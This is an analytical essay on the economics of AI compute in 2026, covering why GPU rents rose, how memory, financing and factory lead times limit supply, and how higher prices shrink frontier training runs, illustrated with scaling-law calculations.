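A price can rise because sellers have less to offer or because buyers want more, and the quantity sold helps to tell these apart. If the price of chips rises while sales fall or slow, that points to supply, because buyers get fewer chips than they otherwise would when chips become harder to make. Fast-growing sales point to demand, since buyers who want more chips usually end up with more of them even at a higher price.

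By this test, the 2026 rise looks like a demand shock. Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-2026, show the computing power of newly sold chips growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Sales growth stayed near that trend throughout, although rents fell for most of the period and rose at the end. Parekh cites a June estimate from JPMorgan that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027.

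However, the test can't detect a small supply problem, and a small one may be enough. A standard approximation shows why:

ln(price ratio) = ln(demand ÷ supply at the old price) ÷ (d + s)

Here, when the price rises by 1 percent, buyers cut their purchases by d percent and sellers increase what they offer by s percent. Both d and s are small in the short run, since developers have customers to serve and a new data center takes many months to build. If they add up to 0.2, a price 53 percent above its expected path requires demand only 9 percent above supply. If they add up to 0.5, demand must be 24 percent above supply.

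An industry whose compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year adds 9 percent in about a month and 24 percent in less than three. Demand running one to three months ahead of schedule could therefore have caused the whole winter rise in H100 rents. So could new servers arriving one to three months late, and a delay that short would barely show in yearly sales figures. Epoch AI also counts chips when companies sell them, which can be well before anyone installs them. The sales data rule out a large fall in chip production, but other evidence is needed to tell early demand from late servers.

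### How much memory prices can explain

Memory is the best candidate for a supply-side cause. HBM's share of component costs had grown to 63 percent by late 2025, while advanced packaging's share had fallen to 15 percent from 19 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's range for the HBM share is 60 to 67 percent given the uncertainty in HBM's own cost, and 54 to 73 percent if the cost estimates for all components are off by as much as is plausible. Chip designers' spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that $30 billion increase.

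Newer chips carry more HBM (80 gigabytes in an H100, 288 in a B300), so its larger share of the cost doesn't prove that HBM itself became more expensive. The larger share does mean that chip costs had become more sensitive to memory prices by the time of the shock.

If components make up a quarter of a chip's selling price and HBM makes up 63 percent of component costs, HBM is about 16 percent of the selling price. A 50 percent rise in HBM prices then adds about 8 percent to the chip's price, provided that the designer passes on only the extra cost. If the entire $50,000 cost per GPU in the earlier example rose by 8 percent, the $2.00 hourly cost would rise by 16 cents.

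Ordinary memory may have mattered more. Besides HBM, which is a special form of DRAM, AI servers contain ordinary DRAM for working memory and NAND flash for storage. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of DRAM would reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. If DRAM had been 5 percent of a server's price, a fivefold rise in DRAM prices would add 20 percent to the price of the server. Server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs had gone up, to protect their margins. Some neoclouds found that new clusters would no longer be profitable and delayed or abandoned them, which kept GPUs off the rental market just as customers were looking for them.

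Companies with large budgets mostly paid the higher prices. Microsoft and Meta raised their spending plans for 2026 partly because of component prices, so their spending is growing faster than the number of chips they get.

This explanation is incomplete, because the owner of an H100 installed in 2024 had already paid for its memory. Expensive DRAM didn't raise the cost of running that chip, yet its rent rose by more than a third. Memory prices can affect rents on old chips only indirectly, by making new chips more expensive and delaying their arrival, so that more customers compete for the installed ones. The memory shortage was also partly a result of the AI boom. SemiAnalysis lists memory among the many products, from fiber-optic cables to gas turbines, whose prices AI demand had pushed up.

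### Who was demanding more compute

The winter rise coincided with a surge in AI use. Anthropic's annualized revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and SemiAnalysis attributes much of the new demand to coding tools such as Claude Code, in which several AI agents may work for hours on one task. Image and video generators also added to demand. AI labs renewed the leases on their old H100 and H200 clusters, so fewer of those chips returned to the market. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents can rise a long way before customers cut back. The firm sells research to the AI industry and its staff use the tools heavily, so its estimate of the return may be too high for an ordinary business.

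In the autumn the evidence was more mixed. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, tracks what tens of thousands of US firms pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Its customers' spending jumped 42 percent in July, then grew only 1.5 percent over August and September combined and 1.65 percent in October, according to SpaceX资讯. Ramp's lead economist told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. Yet Ornn's B200 index rose 48 percent between late August and late November, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. If customers' spending alone had driven rents, the two should have risen together.

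Part of the answer is that compute demand depends on how many tokens people use, and usage kept growing after spending slowed. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid token use rose 79 percent in November while the average price fell 39 percent, leaving spending up 8 percent. It puts October spending growth at 40 percent, far from Ramp's figure. The two sources evidently cover different customers, and neither is a reliable guide to the whole market.

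AI developers also rent compute for their own research. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, when its customers' spending seemed to stall.

Some renters were probably holding compute they didn't need. In early 2026, customers with on-demand GPUs refused to release them for fear of not getting them back. Brokers later told The Information that some start-ups were quietly trying to sublet their servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Such precautionary demand raises rents in a shortage but can disappear within weeks once people expect prices to fall. Its disappearance may explain some of November's decline.

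### What a chip could earn

In a more ambitious version of the demand argument, rents have much further to rise because a smarter model earns more from the same chip. Suppose a developer's revenue grows tenfold in a year, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, while its compute grows threefold. Its revenue per unit of compute has to rise by a factor of 3.3. The developer can achieve this by moving chips from research to serving customers, widening its profit margin, or passing on a higher price of compute. Moving chips slows its next model, and margins can only widen so far, so if revenue keeps growing this fast, a higher price of compute has to account for more of the increase. If compute takes 20 percent of revenue, the developer can afford to pay double the price and still have 60 percent left for everything else.

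Wages give an idea of how high rents could go. If a model running on a single H100 could do everything a human software engineer does, and employers paid the market rate of about $250,000 a year for its work, the chip would earn $28.54 an hour, about 12 times the one-year rent of March 2026.

One objection is that ten million additional engineers would make each of them less valuable. Economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce specializes more and invents more, and the same could be true of AI workers. But immigrants arrive over decades, while AI engineers could arrive within a year or two, so this evidence may not apply to them.

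The calculation also assumes that the model's seller can charge what an engineer costs. Competition can prevent that even when the model's work is as valuable as the engineer's. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's token price halved during a price war with OpenAI, and cheap open-weight models also pulled prices down. Chip owners collected higher rents then, while the developers who rented from them earned less per token. That can't go on indefinitely, since developers can only pay rising rents out of revenue or investors' money.

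In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade, and he lost. People often cite the bet as a warning against predicting lasting scarcity, because high prices encourage producers to find more and buyers to use less. But Ehrlich would have won in some other decades, and the supply of compute responds to price more slowly than the supply of most metals. The recent threefold yearly growth in compute is the product of three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from switching production lines from chips for phones and other devices to AI chips. AI is on course to use 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer production by the end of 2027, up from 60 percent, so there will soon be little capacity left to switch. Without the gains from switching, compute would grow by a factor of only about 1.7 a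 year (1.4 × 1.2).

The reply is convincing for the next year or two, when factories limit how far production can respond. Over a decade, the wager is a better guide, because higher rents will pay for new factories and engineers will find ways to do the same work with less compute. The $28.54 is best read as an upper limit on what an employer would pay under conditions that don't yet exist. It does little to explain why rents rose in 2026, when a much smaller gap between demand and supply was enough to raise them.

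### Lenders' terms

Most neoclouds borrow the money for their GPUs, so lenders partly determine how many GPUs are available to rent. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes the lending terms in July 2026. Lenders typically advanced 70 to 80 percent of the hardware's value and wanted the project's yearly cash flow to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments. They also generally required a company with a strong credit rating to sign a long contract or guarantee the rent.

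Suppose a $50,000 GPU brings in $16,000 a year after running costs, and a lender requires this income to be at least 1.3 times the yearly debt payments. The payments can then be at most $12,308, which supports a four-year loan of about $39,000 at 10 percent interest, or 78 percent of the GPU's price. If the lender expects lower rents, so that the GPU brings in only $13,000 a year, the loan shrinks to about $31,700 and the owner's contribution rises from about $11,000 to $18,300 per GPU. A 19 percent fall in expected cash flow therefore means that a neocloud with a fixed amount of its own money can buy 40 percent fewer GPUs.

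Financing terms had tightened by November. CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to a record low, and the financing arm of the server maker HPE said it would not lend to specialist AI cloud start-ups, according to SpaceX资讯. This tightening came too late to have caused the winter price rise. Nishball and colleagues consider chip production the main bottleneck in early 2026 and financing a major obstacle only from the middle of the year.

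Lenders' preferences made one-year contracts scarcer. A neocloud gets the cheapest loans when a customer with a high credit rating signs for five years, so most prefer such deals. By July, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those asked for the full year's rent in advance. A start-up looking for a one-year contract could therefore face a worse shortage than one would expect from the total number of GPUs.

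Nvidia has tried to loosen this constraint by guaranteeing neoclouds a minimum rent for about six years in exchange for a share of anything they earn above it. Its guarantees could reach $118 billion, according to 中财网. In an example that Nishball and colleagues place at the low end of the range, the guaranteed rent averages $2.36 per GPU-hour, compared with a market rent of $6.75 for a GB300 in its first year. Banks base the size of their loans on the guaranteed rent, so high market rents alone don't let a neocloud borrow much more, and supply responds more slowly when prices rise.

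Tighter credit can also lower GPU rents for a while, because an indebted owner with empty GPUs may accept almost any customer to make the next payment. But it reduces supply later, because clusters that nobody can finance don't get built.

### Tariffs and export rules

Tariffs probably had little to do with the rise. SemiAnalysis doesn't list them among the causes, and a tariff on imported servers adds nothing to the cost of GPUs already installed in the United States. If a new tariff raised the whole $50,000 cost of a GPU by 10 percent, the hourly cost in the example would rise by 20 cents, far less than the autumn increase in B200 rents.

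Export rules worked in the opposite direction by freeing some capacity for other customers. In the autumn of 2026 the US government barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centers in Southeast Asia. Сизов reports that the head of the neocloud General Compute put the freed capacity at perhaps one gigawatt, which he considered a lot but too little to cause a glut. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300s, so a gigawatt would power about 480,000, or 3 percent of JPMorgan's forecast for chip shipments in 2026. Their share of computing power would be larger, because a GB300 is faster than the average AI chip.

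Ornn's head of markets saw one small dip in on-demand rents when the rule took effect, and Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand. B300 rents had been falling since mid-October, so the rule is unlikely to explain all of their decline.

### How much each cause contributed

One-year H100 rents rose by 65 cents over the winter. A 50 percent rise in HBM prices adds 8 percent to the cost of a chip, and if rents had risen by the same 8 percent, the increase would have been 14 cents, about a fifth of the total. If new servers became 25 percent more expensive overall and H100 rents rose in proportion, that would account for 43 cents, or two-thirds. The 43 cents is an upper limit because it assumes that H100 owners who faced no new costs still raised rents by the full 25 percent. It also counts server makers' wider margins as a supply problem, although strong demand made them possible.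 A reasonable estimate is that supply problems, including delayed clusters, caused about a third of the winter rise and growing demand about two-thirds.

Costs explain much less of the autumn rise. On Ornn's index, B200 rents rose by $2.54 an hour in three months. The HBM example adds 16 cents to the hourly cost of a GPU, about 6 percent of that rise, and even a 50 percent increase in the GPU's full purchase price would add only $1.00. Demand, including labs' purchases for research and GPUs that renters hold as a precaution, probably caused at least four-fifths of the rise. That share is a judgment, because nobody has published a count of delayed clusters, and a delay of a few weeks can move rents as much as a surge in use.

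### Why the cause decides whether AI slows

Suppose a production problem slows the growth of the world's compute from 2.5x a year to 2x. After a year, the world has 20 percent less compute than it would have had, a loss of about three months' growth at the earlier rate. Higher rental prices determine who gets less compute, and some training runs or products have to shrink because there aren't enough chips.

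If rents rise by the same amount because developers want more compute, while growth stays at 2.5, AI as a whole has as much compute as it would have had anyway. The higher rent moves compute toward companies with fast-growing revenue and away from smaller buyers. It also gives chip makers a reason to expand, though new factories take years. A forecaster who treated this rise like a production problem, and subtracted compute from the frontier developers in proportion to the rent, would predict a delay based on a chip shortfall that had not happened.

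The 2026 price rise came mostly from growing demand, so it is poor evidence that frontier AI was slowing. It could still delay new models. When customers will pay more for inference, a developer loses more revenue on every GPU it keeps for experiments. If developers respond by moving chips from research to serving customers, the compute behind the next model can grow more slowly even while total compute stays on trend.

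## How long a price rise lasts

A rise in compute prices ends when supply catches up or demand falls. Demand can fall within weeks, but new supply takes months or years because making an AI chip requires several kinds of factory, and supply can grow only as fast as the slowest of them expands.

In the previous section's price formula, demand 9 percent above supply raised the price by about half because buyers and sellers could barely respond (d + s = 0.2). If d + s grows to 1 after two years of building, the same gap raises the price by only 9 percent.

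### Lead times along the supply chain

Chip makers print many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, in factories called fabs. Even a fab with spare room needs months to fill an order. According to Epoch AI, makers produce an AI chip's processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it with its memory about 8 weeks before. When the fabs are full, buyers have to wait for new capacity:

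| What has to expand | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|
| Data center | 8 months to 2 years |
| Advanced packaging | 1.5 years |
| New machines in an existing fab | 2 years |
| Very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Memory fab | 2 years to build, then time to raise output |
| Leading-edge fab for processors | 4 to 5 years, including permits |

Most of these figures come from a September 2025 article by Epoch AI. The packaging figure is TSMC's estimate during the 2023 shortage. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave the figures of two years for a memory fab and eight months for a data center that Amazon built.

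Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, and larger projects take longer to show results. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. At its earlier growth rate it would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would push that to about 2035. The predicted slowdown had not appeared in spending by late 2026. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. Some of that growth came from higher prices rather than more chips, so the growth doesn't refute the prediction.

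The bottleneck has moved several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies advanced packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its packaging capacity almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tightest component. By the second half of 2025, the four largest US designers of AI chips were using nearly all the world's HBM. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the Korean memory maker SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027.

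All the main families of AI processors are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process at about the same time, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). TSMC has run out of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where its machines stand, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for another two years. Power seems to be a smaller problem for now. Stratechery reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that cloud companies had begun arranging their power supply five or six years earlier and now considered TSMC's silicon the bottleneck.

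Toward 2030, the limit on chip production may be the number of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Patel calculates that producing one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the successors to Blackwell, each year requires about 3.5 machines. The processors for one gigawatt take about 55,000 wafers, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other parts bring the total to 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year.

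Those machines cost $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the finished data center. Buyers of compute could easily pay more for them, but money doesn't speed up production much, because ASML depends on thousands of specialized suppliers. Patel expects ASML's output to rise from about 70 machines in 2026 to slightly over 100 by 2030.

### The memory cycle

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. When AI developers began to need much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the makers could not quickly process more wafers, so they moved wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. *The memory shortage is causing a repricing of consumer electronics* (Willison, 2026) reports that HBM used 2 percent of memory wafers until recently and is expected to use 20 percent by the end of 2026.

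A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If the number of wafers stayed fixed while HBM's share of them rose from 2 to 20 percent, the output of ordinary memory would fall by 18 percent and the total number of gigabytes by 12 percent. Capacity actually grew somewhat, so the loss was smaller, but prices still rose steeply. The Next Web reports that one common type of phone memory cost 250 percent more in early 2026 than a year before.

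When ordinary memory is expensive, HBM becomes harder to get. By early 2026, memory makers earned about as much on ordinary memory as on HBM they had sold under earlier contracts, and sometimes more. Chiam and colleagues conclude that AI companies would have to offer more for HBM to persuade makers to move more wafers to it.

High profits eventually lead several makers to build fabs, which open at about the same time two or more years later. The makers have already paid for the fabs, so they keep producing as long as the price covers their running costs. They also add to the glut by continuing to upgrade their production processes, even when demand is weak. Samsung's newest process gets about 70 percent more memory from each wafer than an earlier one.

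*Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) traces four earlier memory booms. Windows PCs, which needed about four times as much memory as older ones, caused a shortage in 1993 and 1994. Companies announced some 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996, and prices fell by more than 60 percent. In 2010 smartphones and cloud computing drove a shorter boom, after which the contract price of one common product fell 46 percent by November. A boom in cloud servers peaked in late 2018 and turned into oversupply in 2019. During the pandemic, customers ordered two or three times what they needed. Prices peaked in 2021, and in 2023 memory makers were losing money.

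These booms usually turned into busts within one or two years. Patel and colleagues expect the current one to last longer, partly because the technology now improves slowly. The amount of memory that fits on a given area of chip has only doubled in the past decade, after growing about a hundredfold per decade in the industry's best years. Only three or four large makers remain, compared with about 20 in the mid-1990s, and they have become more cautious about building. Patel also said in the March interview that he expects no significant output from new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028.

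### What memory prices suggest about 2027

Price increases were already slowing in late 2026. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) puts the rise in DRAM contract prices at about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third. TrendForce, a research firm that follows the memory market, expects much smaller increases from then on. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives its forecasts for ordinary DRAM:

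| Quarter | Forecast price rise |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |

The four increases for 2027 compound to between 8 and 31 percent. If TrendForce is right, memory will stop getting more expensive late in 2027 but will still cost more than it did a year earlier.

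Slower price increases are weak evidence that the shortage is easing, because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases (第一财经, *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%*, 2026). Reports about supply also conflict. Industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expect the leading makers to supply 30 to 50 percent less for two or three quarters, but TrendForce sees shipments growing as makers expand. Both could be right if the makers are cutting off small customers to serve large ones, but an overall fall of that size is unlikely.

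NAND flash storage has already reached the later part of the cycle. TrendForce sees oversupply and expects contract prices to fall from the second quarter of 2027, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). AI servers use far more DRAM relative to NAND than the products consumers buy, so cheaper NAND will help developers only a little.

HBM prices for 2027 are still uncertain. TrendForce's range for HBM4, the newest generation, is $3.00 to $5.50 per gigabit, or about $6,900 to $12,700 for a chip with 288 gigabytes. In the rental example used earlier, each $1,000 on the purchase price added four cents to the hourly cost, so the gap between the low and high prices is worth about 23 cents per GPU-hour. B200s rented for between $6 and $9 an hour in early December, so rents could fall substantially even if HBM stays expensive.

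### How long compute can keep growing threefold

Three factors multiply to give threefold yearly growth in compute: better chips (1.4), new fabs (1.2), and switching wafers from phones and other devices to AI chips (1.8). Better chips and new fabs can keep contributing for years. Patel expects the number of EUV machines in the world to grow from about 275 to 700 between the end of 2025 and 2030, or by a factor of 1.2 a year, the same as the figure for new fabs. The switching of wafers must end, at the latest when AI chips use all of them.

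By the end of 2027, TSMC's 3-nanometer lines will have little capacity left to switch from other products to AI. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI's share of the wafers will rise from just under 60 to 86 percent, which multiplies AI's wafers by only about 1.4. Taking every remaining wafer would multiply them by a further factor of less than 1.2.

But not all AI chips need 3-nanometer wafers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an older 4-nanometer process, and Nvidia was due to ship more of them than Rubins in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of all 3- to 5-nanometer wafers in 2025. If that share grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, it would reach 39 percent in 2027, 70 percent in 2028 and 100 percent in 2029. Phone makers are also moving to TSMC's 2-nanometer process, so AI companies will later be able to outbid them for those wafers too.

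However, old processes are a poor substitute. Patel points out that large models run on many chips at once, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within them. A developer who uses more chips to make up for less powerful ones therefore loses some of the speed that the added chips would provide.

Memory imposes a tighter limit. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would produce only enough HBM to meet 20 to 27 percent of that demand.

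Recent sales also suggest that 1.8 is too high. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so if the other two factors are right, switching contributes a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin.

Switching therefore runs out around the end of 2027 on TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, but probably a year or two later across the industry. A reasonable forecast is that it contributes a factor of 1.4 in 2027, 1.2 in 2028 and nothing from 2029. Yearly growth in new compute would then slow from a factor of 2.5 to about 2.4 in 2027, 2.0 in 2028 and 1.7 from 2029.

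### What could end the rise sooner

Some new memory capacity could arrive slightly before the new fabs. Micron, the third large maker of HBM, bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a company that makes older kinds of chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are increasing production at their current sites. These measures help in 2027, but they add little capacity compared with new fabs.

Shipments of chips that rival Nvidia's are growing quickly. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. However, the newest TPUs need the same 3-nanometer wafers and HBM as Nvidia's Rubin, so they add little to the total supply of compute. Competition from TPUs can still reduce purchase prices by forcing Nvidia to accept a lower profit margin. Chips made by Samsung or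 Intel would add more to supply. Samsung has won orders for two Tesla chips, though TSMC will make them as well.

A fall in AI investment would lower prices fastest. Fabs and data centers already under construction would still open, so rents could drop within months, as memory prices did after the pandemic. But companies would also cancel projects due to open two or three years later, which would reduce supply then.

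Demand would have to slow a great deal for this to happen. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's chips can produce 3.4 times as many tokens each year for a model of fixed size, while token use grows about tenfold. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since many of those tokens come from small, cheap models. Epoch AI also calculated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have served all the tokens in use at the time, if the requests were not too long. A more recent Epoch AI estimate, for work by AI agents, puts capacity growth at a factor of 4.6 a year, which is still slower than the growth in use.

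### Whether money limits the expansion

Fabs and data centers also need financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt for the project. Lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

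About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75 percent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion, which the company repays last, has no guarantee and carries 8.5 percent. On a five-year loan with equal payments, the higher rate raises the yearly payment by only about 8 percent. The guarantee therefore affects how much Anthropic can borrow more than what the compute costs.

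Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings and subleases them to Anthropic, fails to pay.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers. The case supports this for a company with rapidly growing revenue and rich suppliers willing to guarantee its debts, but it is weaker evidence about much larger projects. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, which would take roughly $900 billion of debt at the same cost per gigawatt. Guarantees on the same scale would expose Broadcom to possible losses of several hundred billion dollars.

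The Information takes the opposite view in its introduction to a panel with executives from three neoclouds, saying that capital rather than compute is the main bottleneck. The views differ partly because they concern different borrowers. A neocloud without a guarantee faces much harder borrowing terms than Anthropic did. The largest cloud companies also have less financial room than before. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the combined capital spending of five of them on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing.

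A given budget buys less when memory is expensive. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the large cloud companies' capital spending would rise 50 percent in 2027 and that memory's share of it would rise from 47 to 68 percent. These figures imply that spending on everything else would fall by 9 percent. That is probably too extreme, and by November TrendForce had lowered its forecasts for 2027 memory revenue. But even with a smaller shift toward memory, compute would grow much more slowly than spending.

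### Signs of a level shock or a trend shock

A forecaster needs at least two price readings, preferably a year or more apart, to tell a level shock from a trend shock. In the first section's example, the 30 percent price jump and the slowdown in yearly growth from 1.49 to 1.2 both leave a dollar buying 23 percent less compute than it otherwise would have after a little over a year. A year later, the loss is still 23 percent under the level shock but has grown to about 37 or 38 percent under the trend shock.

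The readings should also cover a full generation of chips, because price-performance improves in spurts. Nvidia had not yet reported any Rubin sales by July 2026. If buyers in late 2027 get the usual improvement from Rubin at the prices they actually pay, the 2026 rise was a level shock.

A fall in DRAM and HBM prices in 2028, after the new fabs open, would suggest that the memory cycle is working as it did before. If prices keep rising, that would suggest that demand is outgrowing supply year after year, or that makers can no longer reduce their costs.

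Higher profit margins alone are unlikely to cause a permanent trend shock. To cancel a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chips, sellers would have to raise prices by 40 percent every year for the same design cost and materials, and customers would eventually stop paying. Slower improvement in chips or memory is a more likely cause of a lasting slowdown. The most likely outcome is a level shock that lasts until late 2027 or 2028, though slower supply growth after that could keep prices from fully returning to their old path.

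## What a price change does to a training run

If compute stays expensive until late 2027 or 2028, developers will have to train several generations of models at the higher price. The extra cost of each model depends on how much of its budget goes to compute, and on whether the developer owns its chips or rents them.

### What goes into the cost of a model

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public breakdown of training costs. It covers 41 models released before the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at its release. Its cost estimate for the final training run includes electricity and the value the hardware lost while the developer used it. On average, AI chips made up 44 percent of this cost, the rest of the server 29 percent, the network between servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent.

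By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, the most of any publicly announced model. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but it remained useful after the run. The cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If that growth continued, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Pay for research staff, including stock, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent.

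Compute's share is probably larger now. The 2024 study assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. Denain and Wu's later estimates of the final run's share imply that developing a model takes 4 to 10 times as much spending as the final run. Z.ai and MiniMax spent 2.5 to 3 times as much on research compute as on all their staff, according to Epoch AI.

### How much of a price rise reaches the developer

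When one price rises and the developer buys the same things as before, its costs rise by:

percentage rise in cost = share of cost × percentage rise in price

The result depends on which price rises. A chip maker's price covers only the chip, while a GPU's rent also covers the server, network, building and power. With the cost shares from the 2024 study, a 40 percent price rise has these effects:

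| Price that rises by 40 percent | Cost affected | Share of cost | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of chips | Hardware and energy for the final run | 44% | 18% |
| Purchase price of chips | Full development, including staff | 23–31% | 9–13% |
| GPU rent | Full development, including staff | 51–71% | 20–28% |
| GPU rent | Compute only | 100% | 40% |

The figures in the two rows for chip buyers are too low for 2026 because memory and server makers also raised their prices that year. The rows for renters matter more for the leading independent developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

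### A run of 10^27 FLOP

Suppose a final training run takes 10^27 FLOP, and each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed. The run then needs:

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 690 million GPU-hours

At $2.00 per GPU-hour, the run costs $1.4 billion, and at $2.80 it costs $1.9 billion. It would take a little over three months on 300,000 GPUs, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the size of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in H100 equivalents.

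A utilization of 40 percent is optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main part of training, and less for reinforcement learning. At 25 percent, the same run would take 1.1 billion GPU-hours and cost $2.2 billion at the lower rent and $3.1 billion at the higher one, the same percentage increase as at 40 percent.

If the developer can spend only the original $1.4 billion, it can rent about 500 million GPU-hours at the higher price. Its run shrinks to 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 71 percent of the planned size.

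Outsiders would have trouble detecting such a change from published cost estimates. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s that ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The highest hourly price is twice the lowest, so the uncertainty about what OpenAI paid is larger than the 40 percent price rise in the example.

### What a smaller run loses

The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, gives a rough idea of how much worse the smaller model would be. It predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of a text:

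loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

If the developer splits its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.767 for 10^27 FLOP and 1.771 for the smaller run. A 29 percent cut in compute therefore raises the loss by only 0.2 percent.

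That percentage understates the damage, because most of the loss is the constant 1.69, which compute can't reduce. The part that compute can reduce rises from 0.077 to 0.081, or about 5 percent. Even going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, which costs ten times as much, lowers the total loss by less than 2 percent. The 29 percent cut in compute raises the loss by about an eighth of that amount.

Loss is also an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Small differences in accuracy matter more in long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the result. A model that gets 99.0 percent of steps right will complete a 100-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time. At 98.8 percent, that falls to 30 percent. This example is only an illustration, because nobody can convert loss directly into accuracy per step.

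The formula is less reliable at this scale because 10^27 FLOP is more than a thousand times the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, and many developers choose to train smaller models for longer than it recommends.

### How a developer can respond

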